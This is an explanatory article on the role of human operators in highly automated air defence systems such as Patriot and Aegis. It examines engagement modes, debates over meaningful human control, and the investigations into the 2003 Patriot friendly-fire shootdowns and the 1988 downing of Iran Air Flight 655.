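# The Human Operator's Role in Highly Automated Weapons

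## What does the human operator of a highly automated weapon do?

A highly automated weapon uses computers to carry out most of an attack. Its sensors detect objects, its software identifies them and ranks them as targets, and in some settings the software also fires the weapon. The human operator follows this on a screen and can approve, start or stop the attack. Air defence systems, which protect ships, bases, troops and cities against aircraft, missiles and artillery shells, are among the longest-serving weapons of this kind. The first versions that could track and fire automatically entered service around 1980.

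Air and missile defence systems range from guns to very large missile systems. Close-in weapons, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, are a last line of defence and reach roughly 15 kilometres. Area defence systems, such as the American Patriot and the Russian S-400, fire missiles to protect a region, a military formation or a group of ships. Ballistic missile defences, such as the American THAAD, reach the farthest and highest.

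At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems, according to a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute cited in Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Patriot alone has 18 user countries, according to *Patriot*, a profile of the system by the Washington think tank CSIS. Bode and Watts, who are international relations scholars, argue that decades of automation have left the operators of air defence systems with a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". Following a single engagement, the firing of a weapon at one target, makes their argument easier to understand.

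### One engagement, step by step

Patriot is a good example because soldiers, army psychologists and accident investigators have all described how its crews work. A battery consists of a radar, a power plant, a set of antennas, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army's early field manual for the system, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part with people in it during an air battle. The crew runs the radar and the launchers from there by remote control. A tactical control officer and an assistant sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), and report that operators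 in a theatre of war typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time.

People make some of the decisions before any target appears. The battalion's staff prepares the tactical data loaded into the computers at start-up, and the crew selects one of two engagement modes according to the unit's standing procedures. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and classifies targets, but a person must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system, once activated, engages targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. A separate setting controls whether targets are identified automatically or manually.

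Suppose the battery is in semi-automatic mode and an aircraft enters the radar's sector. The radar *detects* it automatically, provided the crew has switched on the transmitter and pointed the antenna in the right direction. The antenna stays still while electronics steer the beam. The computer then *tracks* the object by calculating its position, speed and course from successive echoes, and shows it as a symbol on the operators' screens. The crew now calls the object a track.

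Next the software *classifies* the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) or something else. It uses the flight profile, the point of origin and whether the object keeps to the airspace rules for friendly flights. The radar also sends an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken. The track then gets one of six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile.

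The operators have most to add at this stage. They can bring in information the radar cannot supply, such as warnings from the battalion or voice reports from neighbouring batteries, and they apply the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may use force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, likewise writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the radar detects and classifies the object, while people contribute outside information and context. The soldiers who spoke to Drzymala and colleagues regarded protecting friendly aircraft as the tactical control officer's main job.

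If several tracks look threatening, the computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed. The operator chooses one of the targets the system has processed and orders the engagement. Nothing launches without that order. The control station's computer then assigns a launcher and sends it data for the missile. The launcher runs an automatic countdown and fires. In the original Patriot, radar commands steer the missile most of the way. Near the target, the missile detects radar energy reflected off the target and sends its measurements to the ground computer, which corrects the missile's course. The operator can still abort the missile in flight. After it hits or misses, the battery assesses and records the result.

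In automatic mode, the system performs the same detection, tracking, classification, IFF query and ranking, then selects a target, assigns a launcher and fires without an operator's order. The operators "primarily monitor engagements", as the U.S. Army put it, though they can override the computer or engage a target manually. If the crew does nothing, the system fires, whereas in semi-automatic mode it would not.

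Hawley calls the automatic feature mostly all-or-none. The crew can stop an engagement but has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the software's engagement logic while it runs.

Sources disagree about whether a human must approve a Patriot launch in this mode. Bode and Watts quote a CSIS profile that describes Patriot as "nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring human interaction". But Hawley writes that the system fires unless an operator stops it, and according to the Army's manual, it selects and engages targets automatically. Hawley and the Army knew the weapon first-hand, so their account is probably more reliable.

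Other air defence systems offer a similar choice, although Bode and Watts call the first option manual mode. The criteria for firing differ by weapon. In the Russian-made Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, automatic mode reportedly targets every object that the IFF check has not marked as friendly.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual shorthand for the two modes comes from the idea of a control loop. The US Air Force officer John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and people who write about automated weapons ask where the human stands in that cycle. The operator is *in the loop* in semi-automatic mode, where a person must act before the weapon fires, and *on the loop* in automatic mode, where the weapon fires unless a person intervenes.

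Bode and Watts sometimes draw the line elsewhere. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before they attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person has to approve it. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, nobody takes part. Bode and Watts count the third level as on the loop, even though a person must still act before anything fires, because when the weapon operates at machine speed, an approval that must come within seconds can turn into a veto with a deadline. How people behave under such pressure is a separate question from the simpler one of what happens if the operator does nothing.

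Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen object to the newer phrase, "on the loop", in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021). They write that engineers originally spoke of a human in the loop who could halt a system, and that policymakers adopted the newer phrase to put more distance between people and machines. In their view, it implies oversight that nobody can provide, because no single person understands all the sensors, data and code of a complex system, let alone fast enough to step in.

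The choice between "automated" and "autonomous" is also contentious. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, cites the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An air defence system in automatic mode fits that definition, but the British Ministry of Defence described one such system, the Phalanx, as "automated", which suggests more human control.

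An operator's value depends on situational awareness and system understanding. *Situational awareness*, in the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what will happen next. For a Patriot crew, this includes knowing which friendly aircraft are in the air and where they are heading. *System understanding* is a workable mental model of how the weapon's software selects a target and where it tends to fail. Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of the system ranked as the most harmful, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8.

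*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The same soldiers ranked it second from last, at 3.0, and most thought their training had made the danger clear enough. The specialist warrant officers, who knew the system best, worried more about automation bias, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

*Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard for the use of weapons. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. The standard requires people to have real, informed influence over each use of force, so pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target is not enough. Control can come from the weapon's design, such as limits on the kinds of target it can attack, from restrictions on where and for how long a unit may use it, or from how the operator and machine interact at the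 moment of attack, which Bode and Watts consider decisive.

### Why militaries handed the work to machines

Militaries automated weapons mainly to respond faster. In the Second World War, gunners still followed enemy aircraft by hand, and gunsights such as the US Navy's Mark 14 only corrected their aim for how far the target would move before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the sea, where a ship's radar detects them late. Navies concluded that their defences reacted too slowly, and a series of close-in weapons followed, including the Phalanx.

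The number of incoming missiles was the other pressure to automate. In a saturation attack, the attacker sends many missiles at once to exhaust the defence, and a crew that has to handle each one personally will fall behind. Patriot can reportedly track up to 100 targets and guide up to nine missiles at a time, and the S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets simultaneously.

Hawley criticizes the way the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that would have had to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Bode and Watts see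 a self-fulfilling element in this reasoning, because the demand for ever faster reactions creates pressure to automate further.

Bode and Watts collected published response times, measured from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The time is about six seconds for five close-in systems: the Goalkeeper, which is a gun; the Crotale and the Rapier, which fire missiles; and the Kashtan-M and the Pantsir-S1, which have both guns and missiles. The S-400 reportedly takes nine to ten seconds. The Tor-M1 can launch a missile as little as eight seconds after identifying a target, and another estimate gives its crew about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts found no exact figure for Patriot.

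These numbers are the machines' maximum speeds, taken from open sources such as manufacturers and the trade press. An operator may have longer if the radar detects an object far away. British investigators estimated that the crew had about a minute in one of the two 2003 incidents in which Patriot missiles destroyed friendly jets.

### "Minimal but impossibly complex"

Bode and Watts use *minimal* to mean that the operator has gone from active controller to passive supervisor. Machines first took over the physical work of aiming and later much of the mental work of sorting tracks and choosing among them. In automatic mode, the system selects a target, and the operator only approves it or vetoes it before time runs out.

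The operator's remaining task, described as *impossibly complex*, is to catch the machine's mistakes. The operator has to know when to rely on the display and when to question it, and either too much trust or too little can lead to a wrong shot. This requires knowing the software's weak points and having a current picture of the airspace. The operator must maintain both through long periods when nothing happens, then use them within seconds. Because the machine handles the routine cases, the operator also has to question a process that has become unfamiliar.

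Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators have little real control at the moment of firing because they cannot really deliberate, and their control has shrunk over the years as successive software updates moved tasks to the machine. *Meaning-less human control*, a summary by Drone Wars UK, the campaign group that co-published the study, attributes the loss to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators.

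The claim concerns only specific targeting decisions in some situations. It leaves open how much control commanders exercise when they decide where to place a battery or which mode to permit. Watts worded the claim more cautiously in 2023, writing that operators "in certain situations" appear to have found deliberate control difficult, and "on certain occasions" appear to have lost situational awareness and a working knowledge of how the system selects targets.

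According to Bode and Watts, an operator needs three things for control to be meaningful:

- system understanding, including knowledge of the weapon's known weaknesses, such as a habit of misclassifying certain tracks;
- situational awareness sufficient for the decision at hand;
- the capacity to scrutinise the machine's output instead of over-trusting it, which calls for sources of information besides the weapon's own display.

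Bode and Watts assume that the operator must also be able to abort an attack. They want international law to make the three conditions binding, and they support a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that also seeks such a treaty, suggested in 2020 that systems like the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they work within tight parameters, target munitions and allow a human override. Bode and Watts disagree, arguing that the override is often of little use in practice. They add that states, by using such weapons for decades, have come to treat a reduced human role as normal without ever debating it.

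They use two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of entries on 28 air defence systems, published separately as the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021). It covers 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defence systems and six ballistic missile defences, and at least sixty states have operated one or more of them. The entries trace each system's history and upgrades and describe which functions run automatically. They use response time and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once as proxies for how much room the operator has to act. All the material is public, from sales brochures and ministry fact sheets to think-tank studies and news reports.

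Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of their open sources. Many capabilities are secret, and the two had neither watched tests nor taken part in operations. Makers may emphasise a product's autonomy to buyers and play it down before the United Nations, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to publish failed tests. In some brochures, "autonomous" only means that a unit can work without a link to the wider network. Outsiders also rarely know the rules of engagement, which change with the conflict, so a weapon with an automatic mode may seldom use it. Bode and Watts describe their entries as indicative, not definite. Watts later added that open sources generally cannot establish whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike.

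The second kind of evidence describes the operators more directly. Bode and Watts examined five shootdowns, three of airliners and the two of friendly jets by Patriot, because more information exists about what the operators saw and did in these incidents than for most systems in the catalogue. All five are failures, and the study has no comparable set of successful engagements.

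## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets in the first two weeks of the American-led invasion of Iraq: a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. All three people aboard died. Both jets were returning from missions. The Patriot crews believed they were shooting at missiles because that was what their displays showed.

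The Patriot units' job in the 2003 war was to stop Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so nearly everything the crews saw in the air was friendly.

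### The Tornado

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Board had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when the missile hit it at 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 local time on 23 March, the date some accounts give).

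The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the jet. Its track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and it appeared on their screen as one coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. In a Patriot crew, the tactical control officer makes this decision and the assistant fires, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

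John Hawley, who later reviewed the shootdowns for the Army, gives a much shorter time of less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a report on the Army's programme for fitting weapons to their users. The Board's figure is better supported, because the Board reconstructed this particular flight, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing to illustrate how fast missile engagements are. The difference is important because a crew can ask a question over the radio in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

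This crew's battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed.

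### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, units left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody set a launcher back to ready. This meant that readying a launcher, normally a routine preparation, had the same effect as firing it.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* alongside another F/A-18. Near Karbala, they passed Patriot batteries protecting the US Army's advance on Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the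 jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery and the troops it defended. Each report made the operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Central Command's investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White reported seeing two missiles launch and tried to evade them. His father said they destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds.

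Accounts of this shootdown conflict on two points. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, but its summary did not explain how a plane could look like something much faster. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track where there was no object. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own radar seeker. It flew towards the supposed missile, searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

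Accounts also differ on who approved the shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which describes an operator who accepted the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". In Hawley's version, nobody knowingly ordered the launch. This fits the finding about launch status and explains the missile-like track, and Hawley had read the documents of the military inquiries. But those documents are largely classified, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

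### A third incident and two ways of counting

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. The pilot believed an enemy air defence system had targeted the plane. In fact, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the F-16, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Pilots were already wary of the Patriot. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

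American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly jets. The alternative count of three in 12 probably includes the F-16 incident, since the Defense Science Board lists nine missile engagements and three friendly-fire incidents. No Patriot fired at the F-16, so two in 11 is the right figure for how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

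### A wide definition of a missile

Software that sorts missiles from aircraft can miss a real missile or mistake an aircraft for one. Widening its criteria makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very wide because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them just by starting its descent towards the base.

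The Board of Inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Wide criteria make sense for a weapon that the Army may send anywhere, particularly when failing to intercept a missile could kill the crew, but in Iraq the Army knew which enemy it faced. The Board also found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base, so the criteria covered an approach that friendly pilots had instructions to fly. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which defends the crew's decision, however, describes the jet's descent as much steeper than a normal landing.

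The problem was worse because friendly aircraft far outnumbered real missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, about one in 20,000, but they made up almost a fifth of all engagements because there were so few real missiles. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognised every real missile. Over the month, it would have produced about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly jets.

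An operator who understood this would have questioned the label even if the system was generally accurate. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, when most alarms would be real and hesitation would be the greater danger. In Iraq, the Board estimated, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

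### Why the safeguards failed

The IFF system should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The jet carried equipment to answer an encrypted query, called Mode 4, and the ground crew had found it working before the engines started. It apparently failed in the air. The Ministry of Defence summary gives a loss of power as the most likely cause, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew had no reason to use it.

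Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted query, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board suspected that the poor link to headquarters had made the codes harder to obtain. It considered the missing codes a contributory factor, though a power failure in the jet might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The software also used the lack of a reply to an IFF query as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. When the crew saw a missile symbol, the unanswered query seemed to confirm it, but the software had already used that missing reply to make the classification. An independent check would have needed other information, such as a controller's knowledge of which jets were returning to base.

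The military knew that IFF was unreliable. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems when air defences tried to tell friend from foe. He said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that the issue "clearly was not a priority".

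The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships shared much less information than people assumed, and wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". That describes the Tornado case well, but in the F/A-18 case the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and the mistake spread through their communication. A second report is strong evidence only if its source could have been right when the first was wrong. If the same interference affected both radars, their agreement was weak evidence. More communication would have helped only if it had connected the crews to someone with different information.

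### What the Army had taught its crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how Patriot units had reached this point. He described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A later section covers the vigilance research that explains why this pattern is so hard on people. Hawley recalled in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation".

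Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. They agreed that operators had trusted the machine too much, but put most of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. In the team's view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), in *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, point out that Vane's description, taken by itself, blames the operators.

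One of those decisions was about the automatic mode. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told units not to use it. Hawley had worked on early studies that found the software unsuitable for ordinary air defence because it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army believed it had worked very well, but Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

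The apparent success nevertheless led the Army to cut training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles. These were often the newest soldiers in the unit, and the Army soon rotated them to other jobs. The researchers paraphrase one officer as saying that the Army had thought automation did not require well-trained crews. Training focused on completing set drills quickly. According to Hawley, who quotes from the classified report of the Army's board of inquiry, the board criticised these "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

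Tests since the 1980s had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and training and unit procedures did not include a warning about it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the Army discouraged them from questioning the system's recommendations. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test had shown that they could. Hawley's team used the term "undisciplined automation" for this practice, in which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator without asking whether a person can do it.

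The design also gave sceptical operators few ways to influence the software in automatic mode. In the F/A-18 case, commanders improvised a control by switching the launchers to standby, but the director's order accidentally removed it.

Hawley's explanation is more credible because he warned the Army about reliance on automation before the war, in a 1992 paper. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is a revised version of that paper. One of the lead technical specialists on the Army's investigation told him that the original had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But because Hawley had long expected such a failure, he may have been quick to see his own theory in it. His team studied two errors closely and did not compare them in the same detail with the nine engagements in which trusting the system was correct. The British Board provides stronger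 support, because it separately identified Patriot's firing doctrine and training as contributing to the Tornado's loss.

### Was it human error?

US Central Command attributed the Tornado shootdown to the failure of the jet's IFF equipment, found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In Britain, the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament the same day that there was no single cause. Caplin (2004) was summarising the Board of Inquiry, which had found eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolated operation and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading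 instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The Defense Science Board, by contrast, was asking what the Pentagon should fix before the next war, and it judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". It therefore focused its criticism less on one battery's settings than on weaknesses across the forces, above all unreliable IFF and poor information sharing. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the weapon. The British Board was more specific about what went wrong on the night of the shootdown, including criteria that the Army could have tightened before the war.

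The British Board stated some causes more firmly than others. It found that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, that a delay in firing would probably have prevented it, and that a better picture of the airspace would likely have helped. The surest remedy was therefore technical and outside the Patriot crew's control. The crew could have waited, but only by going against their training while a missile appeared to be coming at them.

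The human error is easier to identify in the F/A-18 case, where the tactical director gave an order without realising what it would do. But the order was dangerous only because units were using launcher status as a makeshift safety catch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director on other grounds, arguing that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley called this hindsight bias. If White's father was right about the missiles' flight time, the director had less than ten seconds to notice the mistake and act. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

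Technical faults started both chains of events, and people failed to interrupt them. The Army had made that failure likely by using wide criteria, failing to tell its crews about known weaknesses, and teaching them to trust the display. The cause was therefore mainly organisational, although broken equipment and a mistaken order also contributed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which might have been enough with better information and different training, so this case qualifies Bode and Watts's emphasis on speed.

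### What changed, and what did not

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the US Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for every engagement. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". It made another mistaken shot much less likely but left troops exposed. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

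Commanders also barred crews from leaving launchers fully automatic and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The head of the British air force's Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Engineers later replaced the improvised use of standby with a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement.

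The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and accepted, in Hawley's words, that "the system is not always right". Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification. But their training is not much longer, and soldiers still leave the consoles before they become truly proficient. Hawley's team tested a course built around difficult cases and expert instructors, with good results. Units acquired some of its equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method.

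Hawley reported that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

By about 2020, the Army's manual required a person to order every engagement of an aircraft, according to Brookings. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The requirement for a human order therefore protects a friendly jet only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it classified the track that led to the F/A-18's destruction as a ballistic missile.

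## What did operators know when other aircraft were shot down by mistake?

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired because their displays showed missiles. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that they thought was diving at them, although their consoles correctly showed it climbing. Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt the computer, the cruiser's crew needed to look at what it showed. Comparing such cases requires knowing what the system showed, what the operators believed, what they could not see and what the automation did. Only the cruiser's case has a public record detailed enough to establish all four.

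### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for the Pentagon. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), he could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar picture second by second and most operators' button presses.

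The Vincennes was fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment to the floor of the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airlines. The crew also remembered USS Stark, whose captain had held fire in 1987 as an Iraqi jet approached. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

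Aegis detected the airliner at 06:47 GMT, moments after take-off and 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for flights from Iran. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute left once the plane was about ten miles away. Bode and Watts say the whole event lasted four minutes, but the radar had been tracking the plane for seven.

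The belief that Flight 655 was a fighter came from the IFF equipment. Military aircraft can answer an IFF query in a format called Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, but the operator in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. Fogarty traced this to the equipment, which did not automatically follow a track after an operator selected it. The operator had selected the airliner over the runway and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner's symbol moved out to sea, the equipment kept reading replies from around the airfield, where a parked military aircraft had probably answered.

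The main computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner, but another crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the control room's large screen, which made one operator's mistake look like information from the system. Only one officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, and nobody pursued it.

The crew then came to believe the plane was diving at them. Rogers heard correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed radar data to the ship's commanders, began to report that the plane was losing height. According to the tapes, it climbed the whole time. It was above 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the firing key and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

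The coordinator's own console showed the airliner climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or confused distance with altitude when reading the console. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they are under attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that belief. Other sailors also remembered a descent, some to 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that at least one of them was remembering the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

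Nobody corrected the report. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on the individual consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the boats and relied on an air defence adviser, who had a console but did not check it. The adviser explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The adviser trusted these colleagues and saw no reason to doubt them.

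#### The change of track number

Some accounts trace the false descent to how the computer handled track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The nearby American frigate USS Sides was also tracking the plane and sent its position over a data link as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft and automatically switched to 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who still called up 4474 would have read the wrong plane's speed and altitude.

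Bode and Watts think a mix-up of track numbers probably explains the false descent, and add that the other aircraft was a Navy A-6 landing on a carrier. The tapes partly support a mix-up but don't prove it. An operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 385. But Fogarty did not adopt this explanation. He found that the data link had not confused the two tracks, and the coordinator who reported the descent remembered noticing the new number.

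#### Machine or crew?

The crew, not Aegis, chose the target and fired. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a launch required several human actions, which the crew struggled to complete. The officer coordinating air defence repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the missile operator had to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. On that reading, the problem was under-trust, meaning that the crew disregarded correct output from the computer. Bode and Watts mention this interpretation but blame the complexity of working with such a system. The tapes show that the plane was climbing, but Bode and Watts's study is inconsistent about what the display showed, reporting a climb in one place and a descent in another.

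The equipment as well as the crew contributed to the mistake, although Time headlined the leaked findings *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The radar data were right, but the IFF equipment misled a trained operator, and the large screens didn't show the number that could have exposed the error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could pick out the crucial information.

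Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that, because Rogers already had other reasons to fire. The plane had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. That silence was weak evidence, however. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

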